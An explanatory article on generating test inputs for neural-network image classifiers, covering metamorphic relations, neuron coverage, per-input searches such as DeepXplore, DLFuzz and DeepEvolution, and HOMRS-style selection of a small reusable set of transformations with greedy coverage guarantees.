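# Test generation for neural networks through reusable input transformations

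## How can changing an input test a neural network?

Test generation for neural networks means automatically producing inputs that a trained network may get wrong. A neural network is a program made of many small computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer and passes a result to the next. Training sets the weights from examples, so no programmer writes the rules the network follows, and nobody can check those rules by reading them. Testers have to run the network on inputs and examine its outputs.

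Researchers usually train and test networks that sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes, 0 to 9, on MNIST, a public collection of 28-by-28-pixel digit images with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained a version of LeNet-5, a small network with 268 neurons by their count. It classified 98.96% of the test images correctly and got about a hundred wrong. That percentage describes the images in the collection. It doesn't directly show what the network would do with a 7 from the collection if the page slipped in the scanner and the digit came out turned by 8 degrees.

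### The oracle problem

A tester could rotate an image, run the network on it and compare its answer with the right one. The comparison needs a source of right answers, which software engineers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The oracle problem is that such a procedure is often missing or takes too much work to use. Without a specification or automatic check, a person has to judge the output of every test case. Barr and colleagues point out that decades of progress in generating test inputs automatically have not removed this work, and a faster generator gives the person more outputs to check.

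The problem is acute for learned systems because people build them to answer questions whose answers they do not already have, as Zhang, Harman and colleagues observe in *Machine Learning Testing* (2019). Digits are a mild case, since anyone can label one in a second, but labeling a million by hand is impractical. Other tasks are slow even for experts. Pei and colleagues give the example of malware, where a security professional often cannot tell whether a file is malicious without running it in an isolated environment.

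### Comparing two answers instead of checking one

Metamorphic testing checks a program without knowing the correct output, by comparing its outputs on two or more related inputs. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* as a way to learn more from tests that a program had already passed, which testers tended to set aside as uninformative. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. On a large map, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a, so the tester can run the program again with the end points swapped. If the two distances differ, the program is faulty.

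The standard vocabulary comes from a later review, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of the correct function over two or more inputs and their outputs. The inputs that the tester starts from are source inputs. Those that the tester then builds from them, sometimes with the help of the source outputs, are follow-up inputs. For the digit classifier, let f(x) be the correct class of an image x, let r(x) be the same image after a rotation by 8 degrees, and let P be the network. The test has three steps:

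1. State the relation for the correct function: f(r(x)) = f(x). A slightly tilted 7 is still a 7.
2. Replace f by the network, which gives the checkable condition P(r(x)) = P(x).
3. Run the network on the source input x and on the follow-up input r(x), and see whether the condition holds.

A test can also check relations other than equality. Adding π to the input of the sine function should change the sign of the output, because sin(x + π) = −sin(x). If a database query asks for records that meet any of several conditions, removing a condition should return a subset of the earlier results. The fact that sines lie between −1 and 1 is not such a relation, because it concerns a single input.

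A transformation is a rule that turns any input into a changed input, such as rotating an image about its centre. Most transformations have an adjustable strength, such as the angle of rotation. The metamorphic relation here is the separate claim that the image's class stays the same after the change. The literature uses the term more loosely. *HOMRS* (Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh, 2021), which presents a method for choosing a small set of transformations to test a network with, uses "metamorphic relation" for the transformation itself. It lets rotation vary from −10 to 10 degrees, scaling from 0.9 to 1.1 and contrast from 1 to 2, and it also includes translation, shear and blur.

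Transformations can follow one another. If t₁ rotates an image by 8 degrees, t₂ shifts it two pixels to the right and t₃ raises the contrast by half, then the composition

g(x) = t₃(t₂(t₁(x)))

is itself a transformation, which the HOMRS paper calls a high order metamorphic relation. Each step must produce something that the next step can accept, which is no obstacle here because every step takes an image and returns an image. Order can matter: rotating a digit about the centre of the frame and then shifting it puts it in a different place from shifting it first. Older work on chained relations tested the program after each step. Tambon and colleagues ignore the intermediate images and run the network only on the final one. Composition is useful to a tester because a network may cope with a tilt, a shift and a change of contrast one at a time and still fail when all three occur together.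 It also carries a risk, since several mild changes can add up to a severe one.

### What the comparison can reveal

Suppose the source image really is a 7. The network's two answers can then combine in five ways.

| Answer for the upright 7 | Answer for the rotated 7 | Does the condition hold? | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | yes | both right |
| 7 | 1 | no | rotated image misread |
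| 1 | 7 | no | upright image misread |
| 1 | 2 | no | both misread |
| 1 | 1 | yes | both misread |

In each of the three rows where the condition fails, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, but the check does not show which. Although metamorphic testing does not require a label, a tester who has one for the source image can use it to check both answers, because the relation means that the same label applies to the rotated copy.

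The test misses the error in the last row, where the network misreads the digit in the same way twice. In an extreme case, a broken classifier that answers "7" to every image satisfies every relation of the form "the class stays the same", although it is wrong about every digit other than 7. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, so a program that violates none of them may still be incorrect.

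How much this matters in practice depends on the choice of relations. The same review cites an experiment on six conventional programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations exposed at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. It also credits the technique with finding more than 100 faults in two widely used C compilers using one simple relation. The relation was that deleting statements a program never executes on a given input should not change its output on that input. These results are encouraging, but they come from conventional software and don't show whether three to six relations would work as well for a neural network.

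A violated relation is also weaker evidence of a fault in a neural network than in ordinary software. The route relation follows from the definition of distance on a two-way map, so a violation is conclusive. The relation for digits depends on a judgement that the change is too small to alter the class, and a changed answer is evidence of an error only if that judgement is right. No definition specifies how far a handwritten 7 can lean before it stops being a 7, and a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9. A violation also doesn't point to a faulty line of code, as it might in a route planner. Zhang and colleagues note that the cause may lie in the training data, the learning program or the underlying software library.

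### Neuron coverage

A tester also wants to know how much of the network a set of images has exercised. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage for this purpose. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one image in the set, and coverage is the share of neurons that pass this test:

neuron coverage = number of activated neurons ÷ number of all neurons

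(The formula printed in the 2017 paper has a "for all" sign, which would require every image to activate the neuron. The definition in the surrounding prose counts a neuron once any image has activated it.)

Consider a toy network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.25, the value that Tambon and colleagues use.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright 7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
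| Rotated 7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The upright 7 activates neurons 1 and 3, so its coverage is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. The rotated 7 activates neurons 1 and 2. Together the two images activate every neuron except neuron 4, which raises coverage to 75%. Adding images can raise coverage but never lower it. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, only neuron 1 would count as activated, and the same two images would cover 25%. Coverage does not depend on whether the network classified either image correctly.

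Testers adopted neuron coverage because code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs, is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Testers treated neurons as the counterpart of program statements and assumed that tests which activate more neurons are more likely to expose errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers came to doubt this assumption.

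### Calibration sets and held-out inputs

A transformation's success rate is likely to be too high if it is measured on the same images used to choose the transformation. If a tester tries 1,000 random compositions on 50 digits and keeps the one that changes the most predictions, its score partly reflects a real weakness of the network and partly luck. With 1,000 candidates and only 50 images, some composition was likely to suit those particular digits unusually well. Its score will probably drop on 50 new digits.

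Choosing transformations calls for a separation of data similar to the one used in training a neural network. Developers fit the network's weights on training data, adjust the remaining settings on validation data, and measure performance on test data that played no part in either. The tester chooses transformations using a calibration set of images, which Tambon and colleagues compare to a validation set. Held-out inputs are images that had no influence on the choice, and only the success rate on these shows whether the transformations work beyond the calibration set. This separation is distinct from the one used in training, so a digit that the network never saw during training is no longer held out once the tester has used it to pick a transformation.

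Held-out images usually come from the same source as the calibration images. Two sets are drawn from the same distribution when one random process produces both, with the same chances of features such as thick strokes, slanted 7s and faint scans. Shuffling one collection and splitting it in two comes close to this. Digits photographed on house fronts, with colour and shadows, would come from a different distribution even though the task is still to read digits. Tambon and colleagues claim that their transformations can be reused on new data from the distribution on which the network operates, so a good result on held-out MNIST digits supports the claim for more digits of that kind but does not show whether it holds for the house-front photographs. This limit matters in practice because, as Zhang and colleagues caution, test data usually fail to represent future data fully.

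### One search per image, or one set for all

The 8-degree rotation was arbitrary. The network may still classify this 7 correctly after that rotation but misclassify it after a 9-degree rotation with some blur. Six kinds of transformation at ten strengths each give 60 options per step, so three steps in a row give 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 possible compositions for a single image. Testing all of them on 10,000 images would take more than two billion runs of the network, so a tester needs some way to find the promising ones.

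Per-input search looks for a change that makes the network fail on a particular source image. It can exploit peculiarities of that image, such as a short crossbar on a 7, but must be repeated for each new image. The alternative is to search once on a calibration set, keep a small set of transformations, and apply them to every image that follows. Tambon and colleagues call the first approach "depth first" and the second, which is their own, "breadth first". With five transformations in the set, testing a new digit takes six runs of the network, one for the source input and one for each follow-up. A fixed set cannot adapt to a digit on which none of the five transformations causes a failure, and the saved computation is worthwhile only if the set continues to expose failures on held-out images.

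## How do generators search for variants of each input separately?

A per-input generator changes one source image, runs the network on the result and uses a score to choose the next change. It repeats this until the network fails or the search reaches a limit. It may change individual pixels, the strengths of a few transformations, or the settings of a model that generates images.

### Changing pixels along a gradient

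DeepXplore, the 2017 system for which Pei and colleagues devised neuron coverage, changes pixels. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task, and their disagreement takes the place of a test oracle. If two networks call an image a 7 and a third calls it a 1, at least one of them is wrong. The search begins with an image x that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network, j, at random, and at each step a neuron n that no test has yet activated. It then changes the image so as to raise

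Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x),

where the sum runs over every network k except j.

- Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the image belongs to class c. Raising the sum keeps the other networks on their original answer.
- Fⱼ(x)[c] is the same confidence for the chosen network. The minus sign means that the search pushes this network away from the original answer, and λ₁ sets how hard.
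- fₙ(x) is the output of the inactive neuron. Raising it far enough increases coverage. The weight λ₂ sets how much this matters beside the disagreement.

Suppose three networks classify an image of a 7 correctly, with confidences of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90. The third is network j, and the neuron's output is 0. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the values used for MNIST, the objective is 0.95 + 0.97 − 0.90 + 0 = 1.02. If, after some steps, the confidences in 7 are 0.85, 0.88 and 0.30 and the neuron's output is 0.4, the objective rises to 0.85 + 0.88 − 0.30 + 0.04 = 1.47. The third network may then classify the image as another digit.

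The gradient gives, for every pixel, how fast the objective would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. At each step, it applies a rule that alters the gradient to keep the picture plausible, then adds a multiple of the result to the image. Most of the image experiments used a lighting rule, which changes all pixels by the same amount, so the search could only brighten or darken the picture. Other rules confine the change to one rectangle or add small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. The search on an image ends when network j disagrees with the rest. The program then moves to the next source image, and it keeps cycling through them until coverage reaches a target.

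Pei and colleagues started from 2,000 MNIST images and found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each of three networks. In three repeated experiments, setting λ₂, the weight of the coverage term, to 1 instead of 0 always produced fewer disagreements, for instance 776 instead of 871. Pei and colleagues accept this because the failing images became more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average pixel difference from the source image, which also grows when the changes get larger.

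DeepXplore also depends on having networks that differ enough. When two copies of a small network were trained on sets that differed by one image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the sets differed by 10,000 images, it found one after 257 steps on average. If every network makes the same mistake, DeepXplore cannot detect it.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for a second network. Their program compares the network's answer on the changed image with its answer on the source image, which is the metamorphic check for an unchanged class. Its objective is

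(c₁ + … + cₖ) − c + λ · (n₁ + … + nₘ).

The term c is the network's confidence in its original answer, and c₁ to cₖ are its confidences in the k next most likely classes, four by default. Raising the difference moves the image towards the border with those classes. The n terms are the outputs of m chosen neurons, ten by default. The default rule picks neurons that earlier tests activated often, on the analogy that heavily used code tends to contain defects. Three other rules, which pick rarely activated neurons, neurons with large weights or neurons close to the threshold, performed about equally well.

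DLFuzz keeps a list of images to change, initially just the source image. It takes one from the list, computes the gradient and changes the image up to three times. If a changed image raises coverage enough and is within a distance of 0.02 of the source, it joins the list as a new starting point. If the network's answer changes, DLFuzz records a failure and stops working from that starting point. It moves on from the source image once the list is empty.

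The distance limit therefore determines which images the search continues from, but a failing image can lie outside it. For networks trained on MNIST, the paper reports average distances of about 0.27 and 0.28. These changes are still small, since the paper's manual inspection of all 366 failing images found none whose correct class had changed.

The comparison with DeepXplore used only 20 source images per network. For LeNet-1, the smallest network, DLFuzz produced 47 failing images and DeepXplore produced 20. Part of this gap probably comes from the stopping rules, since DeepXplore stops searching from an image after one failure, while DLFuzz can collect several failures from the same image.

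### Searching over transformations

A pixel pattern computed from one image's gradient has no obvious meaning for another image. Rotation and blur do, and Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, built their search from such transformations. They tested networks that read road images from a car's camera and output a steering angle. Their search combined seven kinds of transformation: translation, scaling, shear, rotation, contrast, brightness and blur. It works as follows:

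1. Take an image from a stack, which at first holds the source images, and empty the list of transformations that have worked.
2. Choose two transformations and a random strength for each. Take the first from the list if the list has an entry, and otherwise pick it at random. Always pick the second at random.
3. Apply both to the image and run the network.
4. If the result activates a neuron that no earlier image activated, save it, put it on the stack and add both transformations to the list. Otherwise count a failed try.
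5. Return to step 2 until the failed tries reach a set limit, then go back to step 1. Stop when the stack is empty.

The search is greedy, so it accepts any immediate gain and never revisits that choice. Because saved images return to the stack, changes can accumulate. For example, a road image that has been rotated and brightened may later be sheared and blurred as well.

Coverage alone guides this search, and a separate check finds errors. Tian and colleagues compare the network's steering angle on the changed image with the human driver's angle on the original. Because no single angle is exactly right, they allow a squared error of up to λ times the network's average squared error on unchanged images. Lowering λ catches more real errors but also produces more false alarms.

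In one of the driving networks, 100 source images activated 46% of the neurons. Applying each of the seven transformations at ten strengths gave 7,000 images and raised coverage to 75%. The greedy search reached 88% with 254 images. The 254 includes only the images the search saved, so we can't tell from it how many the search had to try.

*DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) replaced the random choice of strengths with a population-based search, which improves many candidates in parallel. Each candidate is a list of numbers, one each for contrast, brightness, blur, sharpness, random noise, translation, scaling, shear and rotation. The program applies the pixel-value changes in sequence to produce one image. It then applies each of the four geometric changes separately to that image, because combining them would be more likely to produce a meaningless picture. It also rejects images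 that score too low on structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look in brightness, contrast and structure.

The score for a candidate is

fitness = 0.1 × local coverage + 1.0 × global coverage.

Local coverage is the number of neurons that the changed image activates and its source image does not. Global coverage is the number of neurons that the changed image activates and no previous test has. In the earlier toy network, the rotated 7 activated only one neuron that the upright 7 did not, neuron 2. If no earlier test had activated neuron 2, the rotation scores 0.1 × 1 + 1.0 × 1 = 1.1. If an earlier test had, the rotation scores 0.1. The local term lets the search keep improving its score when few neurons remain that no test has activated.

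Ben Braiek and Khomh tried seven methods for moving the population. In particle swarm optimisation, for example, each candidate shifts partly towards the best settings it has found and partly towards the best that any candidate has found. They used ten candidates and stopped each search after ten rounds, whether or not the network had failed. On MNIST, the seven methods found between 378 and 1,702 failures from 50 source images, and between 774 and 3,601 from 100. Doubling the number of sources gave roughly twice as many failures or more, but each additional source also adds follow-up tests to run.

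### Why the search leaves no reusable set

DeepTest and DeepEvolution both use transformations that can be applied to any image, but neither produces a reusable set of them, partly because of what they store. DeepTest empties its list of successful transformations whenever it starts on a new image, and DeepEvolution saves the failing tests but not the settings that produced them.

The settings would be easy to save, but they would be poor candidates for reuse because the search scores them on a single input, in effect a calibration set of one image. For example, composition A might change the network's answer on only the first of 50 digits, while composition B changes it on 40 of them, including the first. A search on the first digit scores both as equal successes and may keep A.

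Global coverage makes this worse. Once a transformation has activated a neuron on one digit, activating the same neuron on the next digit adds nothing to its score, even though a tester would want to reuse a transformation that has the same effect on many images. The score also depends on the order of the images. Building a reusable set requires a different score, based on each transformation's results across many images, and a rule for keeping only a few transformations.

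### Moving through a latent space

Other generators use a second neural network, a generative model, to produce the test images. The model learns from a collection of images how to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a new image of the same kind. The set of all such vectors, the latent space, has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. A small change to the latent vector can alter the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit while the result still looks handwritten, whereas small changes to raw pixels mostly add specks and smears.

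Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used the same search with three kinds of generative model. The search starts from a latent vector that the model turns into an image the network classifies correctly, and makes a population of slightly altered copies. Each vector's score is the network's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class, so a negative score means a misclassification. Each round keeps the lowest-scoring vectors, splices pairs of them together and adds random noise, which doubles whenever the best score does not change. The search stops at the first misclassification or after a set number of rounds. A simple generative model was enough for MNIST, but for complex photographs, diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, gave more failures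 that human assessors accepted as fair.

Random noise gives a tester little control over how the image changes. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents Mimicry, a tool that steers the image towards a particular class. If the network ranks 5 as the most likely class for an image and 6 as the next most likely, Mimicry generates a 6 and blends its latent vector into that of the 5. It uses StyleGAN, a generative model whose latent vector has layers. The early layers control overall shape and the last ones mainly colour, so the search can blend shape and colour in different proportions.

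A 2026 system builds on Mimicry. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, which pulls a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 the vector does not change. At ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average, which makes the image more typical and the collection of images less varied. Two searches use ψ. Style mixing fixes ψ, blends in a rival class and looks for the smallest blend that changes the network's answer. It repeatedly halves the search range for a set number of steps. If a blend of 0.5 changes the answer, it tries 0.25, and if 0.25 does not, it tries 0.375. First-flip search lowers ψ from 1 in steps, without blending, and stops when the answer first changes.

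For each setting, people judged whether the images that produced 25 changed answers were plausible members of their class. The table below gives the number of accepted failures out of 25, with the number of random starting vectors in brackets. In the adaptive setting, the program lowers ψ for each starting vector until the image passes an automatic screening.

| Search | MNIST digits | Fashion MNIST clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
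|---|---|---|---|
| Style mixing, no truncation | 11 (504) | 23 (431) | 13 (275) |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 (455) | 24 (392) | 17 (158) |
| Style mixing, adaptive ψ | 15 (161) | 22 (169) | 13 (255) |
| First-flip | 19 (499) | 25 (93) | 16 (266) |

Without truncation, reviewers rejected 14 of the 25 digits, so even a model trained to draw digits often produced failures that were not fair tests. Truncation helped on digits, but no search method was best in every setting. On MNIST, adaptive style mixing needed about 11 starting vectors per accepted failure, while first-flip search needed 26. On clothing, adaptive style mixing needed about 8 and first-flip search fewer than 4. According to the abstract, style mixing has the higher rate of fault detection, but the clothing results contradict this. With 25 images per setting, differences of two or three accepted images could easily be due to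 chance.

The same truncation rule can be applied to any latent vector, with ψ setting its strength. But first-flip search chooses ψ separately for each starting vector, so each result is specific to one image.

### Counting the runs

The cost of a per-input search grows in proportion to the number of source images. If the search tries s changed images for each source, testing N sources takes N × (1 + s) runs of the network, where the extra run is for the source itself. DeepEvolution's settings give 10 candidates × 10 rounds = 100 candidates per source. At one changed image per candidate, that makes 101 runs per source:

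- 500 sources: 500 × 101 = 50,500 runs
- 10,000 sources: 10,000 × 101 = 1,010,000 runs

DeepEvolution makes up to five images from each candidate, which raises the count considerably. A DLFuzz search with the default three changes is much shorter, provided no changed image joins its list. The last row shows the fixed set of five transformations from the earlier example.

| Method | Runs per source | 500 sources | 10,000 sources |
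|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, three changes | 4 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Population search, one image per candidate | 101 | 50,500 | 1,010,000 |
| Population search, five images per candidate | 501 | 250,500 | 5,010,000 |
| Fixed set of five transformations | 6 | 3,000 | 60,000 |

The row for the fixed set excludes the search that chose the set, which the tester runs only once. Compared with the 101-run search, the set saves 95 runs per image, or 950,000 over 10,000 images, so choosing it could take that many runs before the advantage disappeared. There is no such saving over DLFuzz. Its gradient takes about as much computation as another run or two, but its total is still close to six runs. A fixed set clearly needs less computation only when the alternative is a long search, or when the tester cannot see the network's weights and so cannot compute gradients. Only measurement can show how many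 failures each approach finds with the same amount of computation.

Some searches also use fewer runs than their limits allow. A search that stops at the first failure needs few runs on an image that the network easily gets wrong. It uses all its runs only on images where it finds no failure or finds one on the last run, and such images are common when the network is good.

### Running many searches at once

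*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, June 2026) keeps the search separate for each image but runs many searches together to try to reduce overhead. Zhang and Sui observed that, on a graphics processor, starting a run of the network on a batch of images has nearly the same overhead as starting one on a single image. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs, had mostly handled one input at a time.

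The program gives each source image its own permitted range for every pixel. In each round it draws a batch from a pool, alters all the images at once, returns any pixel outside its range to the limit and runs the network on the batch. On average, half of the rounds follow the gradient, and the rest make random changes or push pixels towards their limits. Images that activate a new neuron or change the network's answer go back into the pool and are drawn more often. In setting those odds, a changed answer counts ten times as much as a newly activated neuron. The size of a change can depend on the pixel's permitted range, for instance a tenth of it per step, so that pixels with wider ranges change more. The search stops after 60 seconds.

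Zhang and Sui compared this batch version with one that changed images one at a time. The one-at-a-time version had 60 seconds for each source image, while the batch version had 60 seconds for each batch. On CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the batch version produced about 520 changed images per second, up from 15, and found about 61,500 failures, up from 14,562. On traffic signs, with batches of only 14 or 15 images, it was about five times as fast. On TinyImageNet, another photograph collection, it was up to 40 times as fast but found only about 50% more failures.

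The comparison has a weakness: the authors wrote the slower version themselves, because DeepHunter, the existing tool it imitates, has no official public code. They also left out TensorFuzz, an older tool that already runs the network on batches, saying that its code is out of date and incompatible with their tests. The 61,500 failures on CIFAR100 came from 199 source images, about 310 per image, and many may be near-copies of one another. Larger batches also found fewer failures per source image in the same 60 seconds, because each image went through fewer rounds.

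The traffic-sign results add to the doubts about neuron coverage as a guide. Both versions activated every neuron, but the batch version found about four times as many failures. Once coverage reaches 100%, it can't be used to tell a productive search from an unproductive one.

Batching shortens the time a given number of runs takes, but it does not reduce the number of runs a search needs. A tester can also batch a fixed set of transformations, so the two methods still differ in runs per image.

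## How is a small reusable set of transformations learned?

The transformations in a reusable set have to complement each other. Picking those with the best individual scores on the calibration set can produce a poor set, because two strong transformations may change the network's answer on the same images.

### Two selection problems

Let X be a calibration set of N images, P the network and T a pool of candidate transformations whose strengths are already fixed. For each transformation t in T, let

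F(t) = {x in X : P(t(x)) ≠ P(x)}

be the images on which t changes the network's answer.

Per-input search takes one image x at a time and looks for any t in T with x in F(t). An exhaustive search tries the whole pool on every image, so it finds every image that belongs to at least one F(t).

A tester who wants a reusable set has to choose a subset S of T, with at most K transformations, that maximises

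kill ratio(S) = number of images that belong to F(t) for at least one t in S ÷ N.

Because the reusable set S is part of T, exhaustive per-input search finds every failing image that S produces, and possibly more. A tester who uses S accepts missing some failures to run only K changed images per source instead of the whole pool.

Consider ten images and a pool of three transformations.

| Transformation | Images on which the answer changes | Number of images |
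|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 3 |

Exhaustive per-input search finds nine failing images, because no transformation in the pool makes image 10 fail. Suppose the reusable set can hold only two transformations. A and B have the highest individual scores, but together they make only six images fail because they overlap on four. A and C make eight fail, a kill ratio of 80%. Of the nine images that per-input search finds, A and C miss only image 6, which fails under B.

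The inequality applies only when the per-input search is exhaustive and uses the same pool. With DeepEvolution's settings, a search tries 100 candidates per image, which is less than 0.05% of the 216,000 compositions counted earlier. A search that short can miss failures that a well-chosen set finds. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change individual pixels, so they search a different pool and the inequality doesn't apply to them.

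Tambon and colleagues' terms "depth first" and "breadth first" describe how each approach allocates its runs, not the tree-search algorithms of the same names. When they compared HOMRS with DeepEvolution, they had each method produce about 10,000 changed images. DeepEvolution made 100 versions of each of 100 source images, and HOMRS applied five transformations to each of 2,000.

### Greedy choice from a finite pool

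Choosing S is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, the task of picking K sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Here the sets are the F(t) and the elements are images. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance exactly in a practical amount of time. Checking every choice is impractical because a pool of 216,000 compositions contains about 4 × 10²⁴ different sets of five.

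A greedy algorithm builds the set one transformation at a time, always adding the one that reaches the most new images. In the example, it starts with A or B, which each reach five images. If it starts with A, then B would add one new image and C would add three, so it adds C, which gives the best possible pair.

The greedy algorithm does not always find the best set. Suppose one transformation changes the network's answer on images 1 to 4, another on images 5 to 8, and a third on images 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. The algorithm picks the third first because it works on the most images, five. Adding either of the others brings the total to seven, but the first two together would have reached eight.

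Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, established how much a greedy choice can lose. Their result covers functions with diminishing returns, and the kill ratio is one of them: a transformation never adds more new images to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller set contained in it. For the kill ratio, the argument runs as follows:

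1. Let M be the number of images that the best K transformations reach, and let G be the number that the greedy set has reached so far.
2. The best K transformations reach at least M − G images that the greedy set has not. At least one of them would therefore add (M − G) ÷ K new images or more.
3. The greedy algorithm takes the largest gain available, so it adds at least that many. The gap between G and M shrinks to at most (1 − 1/K) times its previous size.
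4. After K steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/K)ᴷ × M.

With K = 5 transformations, the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of the optimum. If the best five transformations reach 90 of 100 images, the greedy five reach at least 61. As K grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The tester can get a better guarantee by trying every transformation as the first choice, completing each set greedily and keeping the best result. For K = 5 this raises the guarantee to about 75%, but the number of computations grows with the square of the pool size. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee more within the same order of computation.

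These percentages are worst-case guarantees that apply only to the calibration images and require a finite pool of transformations. A rotation can take any angle between −10 and 10 degrees, so a tester who wants the guarantee must first choose a finite list of angles, such as ten. The guarantee doesn't cover HOMRS, which searches the continuous ranges and pursues two goals besides the kill ratio.

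### The candidates in HOMRS

The earlier of the HOMRS paper's two versions tested LeNet-5 on MNIST. The later version also tested VGG16, a deeper image network, on SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers. The later version added a constraint that rejects transformations if the network is too uncertain about the images they produce.

HOMRS builds its candidates from six basic transformations. The earlier version gives these ranges:

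| Transformation | Numbers to set | Range of each |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | −10 to 10 degrees |
| Translation | 2 | −2 to 2 pixels |
| Shear | 2 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Scaling | 2 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Blur | 2 | 0 to 1.8 |
| Contrast | 1 | 1 to 2 |

The later version widens scaling to between 0.9 and 1.1. Tambon and colleagues found the ranges by trial and error, aiming to keep each changed image similar to its source. They used the same ranges for house numbers and handwritten digits.

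Each candidate in the search is a set of five composed transformations, each a chain of up to three steps. Each step applies one transformation with one or two strength values, so a candidate involves up to 15 choices of transformation and up to 30 strength values.

Tambon and colleagues limited the chains to three steps to avoid distorting the images too much. They justified using few chains by citing an earlier finding that three to six diverse relations exposed most faults in conventional programs.

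### Three goals

HOMRS scores each candidate set on three goals: high neuron coverage of the changed images, a high kill ratio and low similarity between the transformations in the set. The earlier version calls the last measure neuron similarity because it concerns how the network's neurons respond. The kill ratio already discourages sets like A and B, whose failures fall on the same images. The similarity goal can also discourage sets in which two transformations affect different images but exercise the network in much the same way.

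The printed formula for this goal contains an error. It adds up distances, so it gives the highest value to the transformations that differ most, and minimising it would fill the set with near-copies. The mistake is probably in the formula and not in the program, because the reported results make sense only if a high value means that the transformations are alike. In the earlier version, Tambon and colleagues compared sets chosen by HOMRS with random ones and treated the lower similarity of the HOMRS sets as an improvement:

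| Set | Neuron coverage | Similarity | Kill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chains chosen by HOMRS | 99.7% | 0.73 | 95% |
| Five random chains | 99.0% | 0.84 | 42% |
| Twenty random chains | 99.6% | 0.84 | 70% |

These are averages over 30 runs on MNIST. Five chosen chains changed the answer on more images than twenty random ones, so the choice of chains mattered more than their number. However, the 95% was measured before applying the uncertainty constraint, which might have excluded some of those failures.

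Neuron coverage differs little across the three rows. The unchanged test images had already activated 97.2% of the neurons, so the search had little room to increase coverage. Tambon and colleagues see this as further evidence that neuron coverage is a poor measure of how well a set of tests exercises a network, though they kept it as a goal.

### Surprise in place of neuron coverage

The later version also tries a different coverage measure. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argued that counting neurons above a threshold gives too little information about an individual image, and proposed measuring how much the network's response to an image differs from its responses to the training data.

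The response is an activation trace, a list of the outputs of all the neurons for one image, or of a chosen group of them. Kim and colleagues treat each trace as a point in space and measure straight-line distances between points. For a new image x, distance-based surprise adequacy takes two steps:

1. Among the training images that the network puts in the same class as x, find the one whose trace is nearest to that of x. Call it a, and call the distance between the two traces d₁.
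2. Among the training images that the network puts in any other class, find the one whose trace is nearest to that of a. Call the distance from a to this image d₂.

The surprise of x is then

DSA(x) = d₁ ÷ d₂.

Dividing by d₂ adjusts the distance for how close the neighbouring classes are. Suppose an upright 7 has d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 5, which gives a surprise of 0.4. If the rotated 7 has d₁ = 6 and d₂ = 4, its surprise is 1.5, which means it is further from the nearest familiar 7 than that 7 is from another class.

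To measure coverage using surprise, Kim and colleagues divide the range from 0 to an upper bound into equal buckets and calculate the share that contain at least one image. With a bound of 2 and four buckets, the upright 7 falls in the first bucket and the rotated 7 in the third, so together they cover 50%. An image with a surprise of 2.7 is above the bound and adds no coverage. The bound is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum, and an extremely surprising image may have nothing to do with the task. A few changed images cannot fill all the buckets because each image falls in at most one, whereas a single image can activate many neurons.

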